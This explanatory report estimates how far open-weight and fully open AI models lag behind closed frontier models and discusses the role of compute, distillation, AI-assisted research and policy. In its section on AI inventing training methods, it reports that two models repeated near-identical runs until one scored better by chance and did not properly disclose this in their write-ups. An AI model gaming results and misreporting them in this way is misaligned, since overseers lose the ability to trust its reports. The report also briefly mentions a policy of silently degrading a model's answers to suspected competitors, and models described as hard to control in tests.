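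AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched a month after GLM-5.2, did not fully repeat it. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in cyber security was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind. The April jump may explain why this gap is near the top of AISI's range, but the two institutes used different tests.

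Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

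Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) half-jokingly extended a line through the lags on one benchmark and projected that they would reach zero around 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

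The table puts the main measurements side by side.

| Source | Date or period | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general index | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average, 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine public and private tests | 8 months |
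| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | First open and closed models to cross each threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general and cyber tests | 6 months in general, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests | 4–7 months |
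| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | November and December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 175 days at release |

### How far fully open models trail

All these figures describe the best open-weight models. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full data recipe. Fully open models matter most to independent researchers, but hardly anyone reports how far behind they are, partly because indexes need many benchmark results for each model. Epoch AI's October 2025 data, for example, listed the 13-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 2 without a score.

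Ai2's release of Olmo 2 32B in March 2025 gives a rough estimate of how far fully open models lag. Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI* describes the model as comparable to the original GPT-4, which came out 24 months earlier. By Epoch AI's count, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, about ten months less than Olmo 2 32B.

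Ai2 (2025) calls Olmo 2 32B the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scores higher than GPT-4o mini on Epoch AI's index, five days after GPT-4o mini came out. By this comparison, fully open models were about eight months behind open-weight ones. Ai2 released its first complete recipe for a reasoning model, Olmo 3, ten months after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

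Fully open models would be 12 to 18 months behind the frontier if they trail open-weight models by eight to ten months and open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight. This estimate is fragile because it depends on one developer, on models from 2024 and 2025, and on comparisons that mix Ai2's tests with Epoch AI's. The lag may have grown since, because the leading open-weight models now have around a trillion parameters or more, while the largest Olmo model has 32 billion.

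The gap has narrowed among small models, at least by their developers' own tests. *Instella* (2025) reported that earlier fully open models with 3 billion parameters trailed open-weight ones "by a considerable margin" in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A month later, *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) presented a fully open 2-billion-parameter model that narrowed the gap further. By September 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) described a fully open model with 2.8 billion active parameters that matched or beat open-weight models with about as many. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, with 8 billion parameters, follows instructions better than every model Xu and colleagues compared it with, including open-weight ones.

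Groups with very little money are further behind. *Puro-2B* (2026) gives an open recipe for training a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards for no more than $5,090. The recipe was meant to match Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, which came out 26 months earlier, in June 2024.

### What a lag reveals about the spread of methods

The lag between open and closed models measures only the spread of capability. An open developer can match a closed model's score by distilling it, using more compute or finding another method, even if the closed lab's method stays secret. A university that knows every published method can still be years behind because it has so few chips. The lag also looks shorter than it is if the closed lab used its model internally for some time before releasing it.

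Differences in compute don't fully explain the lags either. Amazon owns far more AI chips than Moonshot can use, yet on 3 December Amazon's best open model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Lambert puts the usual lag at four to six months for Chinese open models and eight to nine for American ones, with Ergo an exception. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says American open models lag because most of the best researchers work at the closed labs. Distillation may also explain Moonshot's lead, given the accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The lags alone can't show which explanation is right.

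The results for small models are better evidence that methods have spread. When a fully open model matches open-weight models with about as many active parameters, its developers probably know most of the methods that matter at that size. The larger lag among the most capable models would then come mainly from having less compute. This inference is still uncertain, because fully open developers can also train on text written by stronger models.

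To measure directly how a method spreads, researchers would have to record when each developer started using it. Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is one traceable case. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Instella-MoE used a modified version in September 2026. Researchers can trace such dates only for published methods.

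## What will widen or narrow the gap

Open models may fall further behind or catch up, depending on how fast each side's compute grows, how quickly methods spread and which models the leading labs release. A simple model can help compare these factors, but it is an illustration, not a forecast.

Assume that capability depends only on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each year the leader's compute grows by a factor c and its efficiency by a factor a, so its effective compute grows by a factor ac. A follower has r times less compute, which grows at the same rate, and learns each method t years after the leader. Its efficiency is then a^t times lower than the leader's, and its effective compute r × a^t times lower. The lag T is the time the leader took to grow by that much:

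(ac)^T = r × a^t, so T = (ln r + t ln a) ÷ ln(ac).

Reasonable round values are a = 3 and c = 4. The first is close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, and the second is about the recent growth in the leaders' compute.

| Follower's compute | Lag if methods spread at once | Lag if they take six months | Lag if they take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
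| A tenth | 11 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| A hundredth | 22 months | 25 months | 28 months |
| A thousandth | 33 months | 36 months | 39 months |

In this model, open-source developers who learn every method six months late fall less than three months further behind, because compute provides 56 per cent of the leader's progress (ln 4 ÷ ln 12).

### Why the measured lag is shorter

Open-weight models were on average only four months behind the frontier in early 2026. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it grows about 2.3-fold in four months (12^(1/3)). A company that is four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute has therefore made up the remaining factor of more than four in some other way, or the tests overstate its models' capabilities.

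Both are probably true. On private benchmarks the lag was eight to ten months, which corresponds to a five- to eightfold gap in effective compute. That leaves a factor of less than two to explain. Distillation could easily account for that, and if it saves several-fold, it might explain even the factor of four. Software may also have improved faster than threefold a year since reasoning models arrived. If it improved tenfold a year, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of 7.5 months instead of 11.

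In the formula, T also starts on the day the leader has a model, so any internal use before release makes the measured lag shorter than T.

Several assumptions are wrong. No single delay t applies to all methods, since DeepSeek matched o1's reasoning in four months, while a secret way to save 20 per cent of compute may never become public. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so a follower with smaller runs gains less from them even if it knows them all. It is also hard to choose r for a fully open group. Ai2 has roughly a thousandth of a frontier developer's chips, which implies a lag of 33 months, but Olmo 3 took about a sixtieth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, which implies 20 months. The rough estimate from actual models was 12 to 18 months.

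### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a lab with less compute than the leaders probably can't close the gap. To do so, it would need savings that rivals with more compute don't share. Epoch AI considered three possible sources of such savings: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models.

Epoch AI sees no reason why labs with less compute should invent faster than richer labs, which can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Scaling laws, reasoning models and large language models built on the Transformer all came from OpenAI and Google. Other important ideas, such as Muon and multi-head latent attention, came from elsewhere, but anyone can use them. Copying also helps both groups, and only distillation clearly favours labs that are behind. Epoch AI guesses that distillation's saving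 is several-fold but less than tenfold.

This conclusion fits the measured lag fairly well. If distillation shrinks a tenfold gap to between twofold and 3.3-fold, the formula gives a lag of three to six months. A follower could then stay close to the frontier for years without reaching it.

Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a compute-poor lab catch up. It is also unsure how the compute gap will change. It tentatively guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and more likely to widen, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips each. Beyond that, Chinese labs might rent more chips abroad,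 smuggle them or buy better ones made in China. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

The lag for open models depends heavily on which companies publish their weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1. A company with a large cluster can shorten the lag more by publishing its weights than years of work on efficiency would, provided its models are good. Amazon has the chips, but its Ergo model was still about six months behind.

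### Cheaper training helps the leader too

People often expect falling costs to erode the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not happen. They describe the performance p that a developer gets for an investment i as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

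When training costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the one with the largest budget, can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose the cost of training falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, through a threefold improvement in software and a 1.4-fold improvement in hardware. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could then reproduce a new capability after 3.2 years. By that time, the leader's unchanged budget would also be a hundred times as effective, and the leader would probably have found capabilities that the smaller developer lacks.

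Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves, then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some methods private, both of which widen the gap. Released weights narrow it immediately because other developers can use the model without paying to train it.

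The gap can also close if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now barely improves them. Few uses of language models are that simple. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a developer with a slightly better model may take most of the reward. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because they have built their work around its products. Heim and Pilz concede in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, that it is far from clear how competition between developers will develop.

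### The case that small developers catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else, because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. For both, the error L depends on effective compute C:

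L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 in the formula is error that no model can remove. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 1e20 FLOP. Both benefit from hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Putting these values into the formula gives the figures below.

| Years | Frontier developer's spending per run | Frontier developer's removable error | Meek developer's removable error | Difference |
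|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then declines, even though by year 15 the frontier developer spends almost 200 million times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

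Measured in time, though, the meek developer falls steadily further behind. Its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold, so after ten years it reaches the level the frontier developer had after 5.2. Its lag is then 4.8 years and still growing, even though the difference in error has fallen to less than half its peak. Whether small developers are catching up can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured in error or in time.

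A Chinese open-weight company is in a better position than the meek developer because its budget grows. If it always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, its lag stays constant and its removable error stays 43 per cent higher than the leader's (10^0.155 = 1.43). The absolute difference between the two errors shrinks as both fall.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. The comparison by price may favour small users because the cost of running a model falls even faster than the cost of training one. The paper cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a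 year. Someone who only wants to use a good model may therefore catch up long before someone who wants to train one.

The theory also applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, which may keep producing new skills as compute grows. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

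### Two ways to measure the same gap

All three authors returned to the question a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether small developers catch up depends on how one measures capability. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor a. They call a measure "meek" if

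P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows,

and "mighty" if the difference persists. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers eventually get close to the limit. A measure without one is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they always converge in the end. The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no such limit. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's measurements of task length, assuming that the length doubles every seven months at the frontier and that a developer with a fixed budget progresses at 55 per cent of the leader's pace. Both start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their constants give these values:

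| | Leader, 3 years later | Fixed budget, 3 years later | Leader, 10 years later | Fixed budget, 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 75% | 42% | over 99.9% | 97% |

Between the third year and the tenth, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 32 percentage points to less than 3, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from 5-fold to about 210-fold. By the tenth year, a customer with one-hour jobs would hardly notice the difference between the two models, but only the leader's could do seven years of work without supervision. These numbers are stylised, and closed models' task lengths have recently doubled faster than every seven months.

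Even on a bounded test, the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in scores or in failures. Suppose one model fails 1 per cent of the time and another 0.1 per cent. Their scores differ by less than a percentage point, but a company that runs a million tasks gets 10,000 failures from the first and 1,000 from the second. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so the developer with more compute keeps its advantage in reliability.

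Ranking also matters when developers compete for a single contract, because the best model wins however small its lead. It stops mattering to an independent researcher once open models are good enough for their study.

### How much depends on shared progress

Both papers assume that better algorithms reach everyone, which is the point in dispute. In their models, the small developer's efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year even though it discovers nothing. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but argue that the result for bounded measures holds as long as some progress is shared, because the small developer still approaches the limit eventually.

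The meek developer in the 2025 paper could take a long time to catch up, depending on how much algorithmic progress reaches it. With all of that progress, it halves its removable error every 3.3 years. With half (in logarithmic terms), halving would take 5.2 years, and with none, cheaper hardware alone would need 13 years. The developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated suggest that some but not all of the progress spreads, and the share probably differs between methods.

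Slower diffusion doesn't change the mathematical limit, but that limit describes the distant future and is little help to a group planning its next three years of research. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that even where small developers eventually catch up, the gap first grows, and governments may face a concentrated industry for a substantial period.

### Using AI to do the research

Leading labs now use their own models to develop the next ones. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard because a company with more chips can run more copies of a better model on its research, and so pull ahead even if the compute gap stays the same.

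AI systems already do a large amount of work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. A researcher at the 90th percentile of token use goes through more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices. Ai2's whole compute bill for Olmo 3 would cover about 390 days of that use. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

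More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct test, a pilot that gave researchers eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear numerical target, which suits AI models well. Open developers in most countries can pay for Fable 5 too, so this speed-up widens the gap only if the labs have even better models for internal use or can afford far more tokens.

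At least one lab uses better models internally than it releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic used an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much such models help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's ways of using AI in research may therefore spread more slowly than a published training method.

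### Can models invent training methods?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

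On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. Its method made training slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol also seemed to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until one scored better by chance, and neither write-up disclosed this properly. A lab that used these agents would need people to check every result.

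Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. A small group that wants to adopt a software improvement might hope to give an agent the published paper and get a working method back, but the agents in this test couldn't reliably do that, even for a method that was probably in their training data.

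The evaluation covers only one method, and Owen and Bye expect rapid progress. Prime Intellect found something similar when it ran agents without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, though they differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. The models keep improving on tasks whose results a computer can check. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of its performance in a version of the speed contest that produced Muon. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

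Faster research can shorten or lengthen the lag, depending on whether the new methods spread. Suppose AI raises the growth of the leader's efficiency from threefold to fourfold a year. If the new methods spread at once, a follower with a tenth of the compute is 10 months behind instead of 11, because everyone progresses faster. If the leader keeps the extra gain to itself, the gap in effective compute grows from tenfold to about 18-fold in two years. The lag rises only to about 12.5 months, because the leader now makes more progress each month. Studies that report the lag only in months would therefore miss most of the change.

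Compute could limit the effect, because someone still has to run the experiments that agents propose. If ideas become easy to generate and large experiments stay expensive, the developer with the most compute for experiments gains the most.

### Models that stay inside the lab

So far the labs have usually sold their best models, which let other developers use, study and distil them, but that may be ending. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios about the internal debates. Many employees doubted that anyone could release the models safely, because they were hard to contain or control in tests. Some people at the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop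 training new ones.

Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Partial restrictions already exist. In September, OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

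Withholding a model shortens the measured lag but lengthens the real one. If the best public closed model stays the same for six months, open models keep approaching it and may pass it, while the lab's own researchers work with something much better. Followers also can't distil from the withheld model. In the formula, a company that uses distillation to narrow a tenfold gap to threefold is about five months behind the model it can copy. Without distillation, the lag goes back towards 11 months. This change would be gradual, because older models remain available and followers can keep the data they have already collected.

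Other developers would still learn that something is possible. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trained the model. According to Mills, some see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits, but open developers would have much less to examine and distil.

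### If compute growth slows

The leaders can't multiply their spending indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues point out that further increases depend on revenue, which has so far risen fast enough to justify them. Companies that hold back their best models give up some of the income that would pay for the next cluster.

A general slowdown would make the lag longer. If everyone's compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind instead of 11. If compute stopped growing, the follower would be 25 months behind. The follower would be no worse relative to the leader than before, but the leader would have taken longer to build up its tenfold advantage. Software would probably also improve more slowly, since researchers would have less additional compute for experiments and fewer chances to use methods that help only at larger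 scales.

A slowdown that affected only the leaders would help followers. If the leader's compute doubled each year while the follower's quadrupled, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold in two years and the lag to about six months. Chinese companies would need many more chips to grow that fast. Independent groups with fixed grants would gain much less. In the meek-models calculation, stopping the growth in the leader's spending after five years made little difference to the gap in error, because by then additional compute was improving the leader's models very little.

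Safety concerns could pause frontier training before money runs out. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. If the leaders stopped training for four months and open-weight companies kept their current pace, open models would catch up with the frontier on public benchmarks. Companies that rely on distillation would struggle to keep that pace, because the models they distill from would have stopped improving.

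## Policies that change who can experiment and what spreads

Governments, companies and donors can also change the gap deliberately, and they disagree about whether to shrink it. The formula for the lag gives a rough estimate of what their proposals would do. At the growth rates assumed earlier, doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by just over three months, and halving its compute lengthens the lag by the same amount. Learning every method six months sooner shortens the lag by slightly less than doubling compute does.

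### The case for wider access

Lambert lists several motives for supporting open models. Some investors and large companies want to protect their own businesses, for example by lowering the price of products that complement their own. Scientists want models they can study and teach with. Others don't trust one group to govern the technology, or question why anyone should control it. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's models, argues that long-term innovation and safety both depend on openness.

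Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned with who can do research at the frontier. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but thinks this is a reason to have more researchers studying it. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly find and correct mistakes. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, but they can hardly use the systems built on those ideas.

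Konwinski's example of concentrated power is an Anthropic policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

Mozilla argues for owning AI tools rather than renting them. It cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone. No company would have rented them these tools. But such projects need little compute, so they depend far more on free weights and software than on frontier-scale experiments.

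### The case for slower diffusion

In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier sees slower diffusion as a way to gain time before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, because the leading developer gets there sooner if it can use what others share, and more contenders make the race more competitive. Cottier would like fewer leading developers, with the more responsible ones further ahead. Cottier also wants outsiders to scrutinise the leaders and do some research of their own, mainly on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended).

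Barnett worries that efficient methods could make regulation unworkable. If dangerous capabilities take less compute every year, governments may eventually be unable to monitor all the relevant chips. Barnett thinks it is probably worth slowing development somewhat to make it safer, but acknowledges that this would also delay AI's benefits.

The two camps also disagree about how openness affects the frontier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Cottier expects published research to speed up frontier development. Both could be right, since published methods help leading developers train models, while free models take away their customers. So far, open models don't seem to discourage investment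 much, because Anthropic's spending on compute has quadrupled each year with open models only months behind.

### Public computers

Public research compute addresses the argument's second step, that most developers can't test methods at the size of the largest models. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models provided by companies and public agencies. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NAIRR's pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The National Science Foundation, which leads NAIRR, counts more than 25 private partners.

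In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The award pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, and the partners supply the chips. If the centre spent the whole award on renting H100s at $2 an hour, each of 900 teams would have less than half an H100 for the five years. That much compute can support many useful small experiments, but the programme can hardly change who tests methods at full size unless it gives a few teams very large allocations.

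In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's open models, about half from each. That is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half, but it equals the compute cost of 55 models like Olmo 3. The funding also spreads methods, because Ai2 publishes its data and code. Researchers who study the inner workings of models are among the heaviest users of Olmo, according to Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*.

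Europe has larger public machines. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, more than twice as many as Switzerland's Alps. The table shows how long each machine would need for a training run like Kimi K2.5's if it did nothing else. These estimates are based on treating each GH200 as one H100 and assuming the same speed per chip as in the earlier estimates for 8, 100 and 1,000 chips.

| Machine | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time for one run |
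|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, newest section | 1,456 | 4 months |
| Alps | 10,752 | 16 days |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 2.4 hours |

Some public machines are large enough to train a model of the size Chinese open-weight companies release, and even to repeat the run with a different method. But these machines serve many fields of science, and few teams could get a whole one for weeks. The first Apertus model's poor results in mathematics also showed that hardware alone isn't enough.

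The European Union has planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is roughly 6 per cent of the number of H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's fleet is still growing. Public machines can bring open developers closer to the frontier, but only if governments keep replacing them. A machine that stays the same size while the leaders' compute quadruples falls about seven months further behind each year.

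### A shared open model

Companies that depend on open models could pay for one together. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that they eventually will, because training a competitive model is starting to cost billions of dollars and giving it away earns little. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu may struggle to fund further growth. Nvidia supports open models to sell chips, but it could stop if its Nemotron models competed too directly with its largest customers or it decided to keep its best model for itself.

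Under this proposal, each member would pay between a fiftieth and a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or $20 million to $100 million for a model that costs $1 billion. In return, members could influence decisions such as the model's size and get early access to build tools for it. The full $1 billion equals about nine days of Anthropic's recent compute spending.

A consortium would save the most compute by sharing research, which accounts for about 80 per cent of the total by Lambert's estimate. If five companies each planned to develop a similar model, they could run the experiments once instead of five times. Outside developers would learn the methods only if the consortium also released its data, code and failed experiments.

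Lambert suspects that a consortium to train a shared model will fail. To train a good model, a team has to fit every part of the process to its own needs, but a consortium has to serve many members whose needs differ. Members would also have reason to keep their best improvements private and build them on top of the shared model. Nvidia has started a Nemotron Coalition, but one wealthy company is paying for it, so it is a weak test of whether many companies would fund a model together.

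Konwinski proposes a similar pool for research, which would combine public money, philanthropy and company contributions to give university scientists frontier-scale compute. Konwinski concedes that the pool would not match the largest labs' budgets, but scarcity might lead its researchers to ideas that the labs overlook.

### Training over the internet

Groups without a large cluster can also train a model together on chips in many places. This is difficult because, in ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, and each exchange can be as large as the model. With this simple method, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over internet connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

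In 2026, Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that was at the time the largest that independent participants had trained together from scratch. Each participant kept a full copy of the model, trained it for a while on its own text, and then sent the others a summary of how its weights had changed, compressed to make it more than 146 times smaller. Participants could join without approval, so the project scored their contributions and rewarded the useful ones, which discouraged cheating.

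By the usual formula, the run took 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8e23 FLOP. That is less than half the compute used for Olmo 3, a twelfth of that used for Kimi K2.5 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Since then, Macrocosmos has announced a distributed run with 100 billion parameters in *Orion-100B*, but the parameter count alone isn't enough to calculate how much compute it took.

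Joining a distributed training run is expensive. About 20 participants took part in the Covenant run, each with eight Nvidia B200s, because every participant's machine had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos estimates the cost at about $50 an hour per participant, so the group would have paid around $24,000 a day. They could have rented the same number of chips in one data centre for that money and avoided the communication problem. Distributed training is most useful to groups that already own chips in different places, such as universities.

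Frontier developers can also use decentralized training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a ten-gigawatt run spread over many sites because no single site could easily supply that much electricity. The run could complete 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B's training used. If decentralized training helps large companies get around electricity shortages, it could widen the gap.

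### Export controls on chips

Export controls affect how many chips a follower can use. Until recently, American rules mainly limited what companies could ship to China, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a third country. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments (BIS, 2026). The chairman of the House committee on China said the rule would help protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

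Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that is about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit allows

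12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

With that many chips, a Chinese company could train a model like Olmo 3 in six weeks, but would need nearly eight months for one like Kimi K2.5. The limit therefore allows most experiments on new methods but makes training a flagship model impractical. The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, which should make it harder to split one large job among several sites.

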